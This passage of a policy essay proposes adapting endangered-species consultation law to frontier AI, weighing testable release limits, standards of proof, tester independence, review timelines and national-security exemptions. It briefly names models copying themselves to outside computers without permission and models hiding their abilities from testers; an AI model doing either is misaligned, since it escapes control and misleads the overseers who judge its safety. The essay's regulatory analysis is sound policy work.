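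A ceiling expressed as a probability would be hard to use, however. Nobody can count averted AI catastrophes the way biologists can often count animals, and experts' estimates could differ as widely as they did for gain-of-function research. Regulators could more easily limit things that testers can observe. They might forbid releasing any model that can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there without permission, or giving the public a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. Models might still hide their abilities, and experts would still disagree about words such as "substantial", but they would be disagreeing about something they could test.

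The law would also have to state how sure the experts must be, or a court might set that standard itself, as it did in the lobster case. For a danger that could kill many people, Congress might choose a lower standard, such as a credible possibility backed by at least two independent tests.

Independence would be harder to secure. The wildlife services don't build dams, and they have biologists who have studied the species for years. The federal centre that tests AI models has little money and uncertain independence from the White House. Time is also a problem. Formal consultation and the opinion that follows normally take up to 135 days, compared with 30 for the voluntary federal review of AI models. The expert body might finish in 30 days if its staff had access throughout training, because they could start work before the model was finished.

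Section 7 also covers only federal actions, and a private company needs no federal permit to train a model. Congress would therefore have to create a permit or limit the procedure to models that the government buys. Either way, the pressure for exceptions would be strong because the armed forces want the most capable models for themselves. A national-security clause like the one behind the Gulf exemption would make the limit easy to remove. Congress could instead require a committee to vote in public on each exemption, give its reasons, set an end date and send any secret evidence to a judge.
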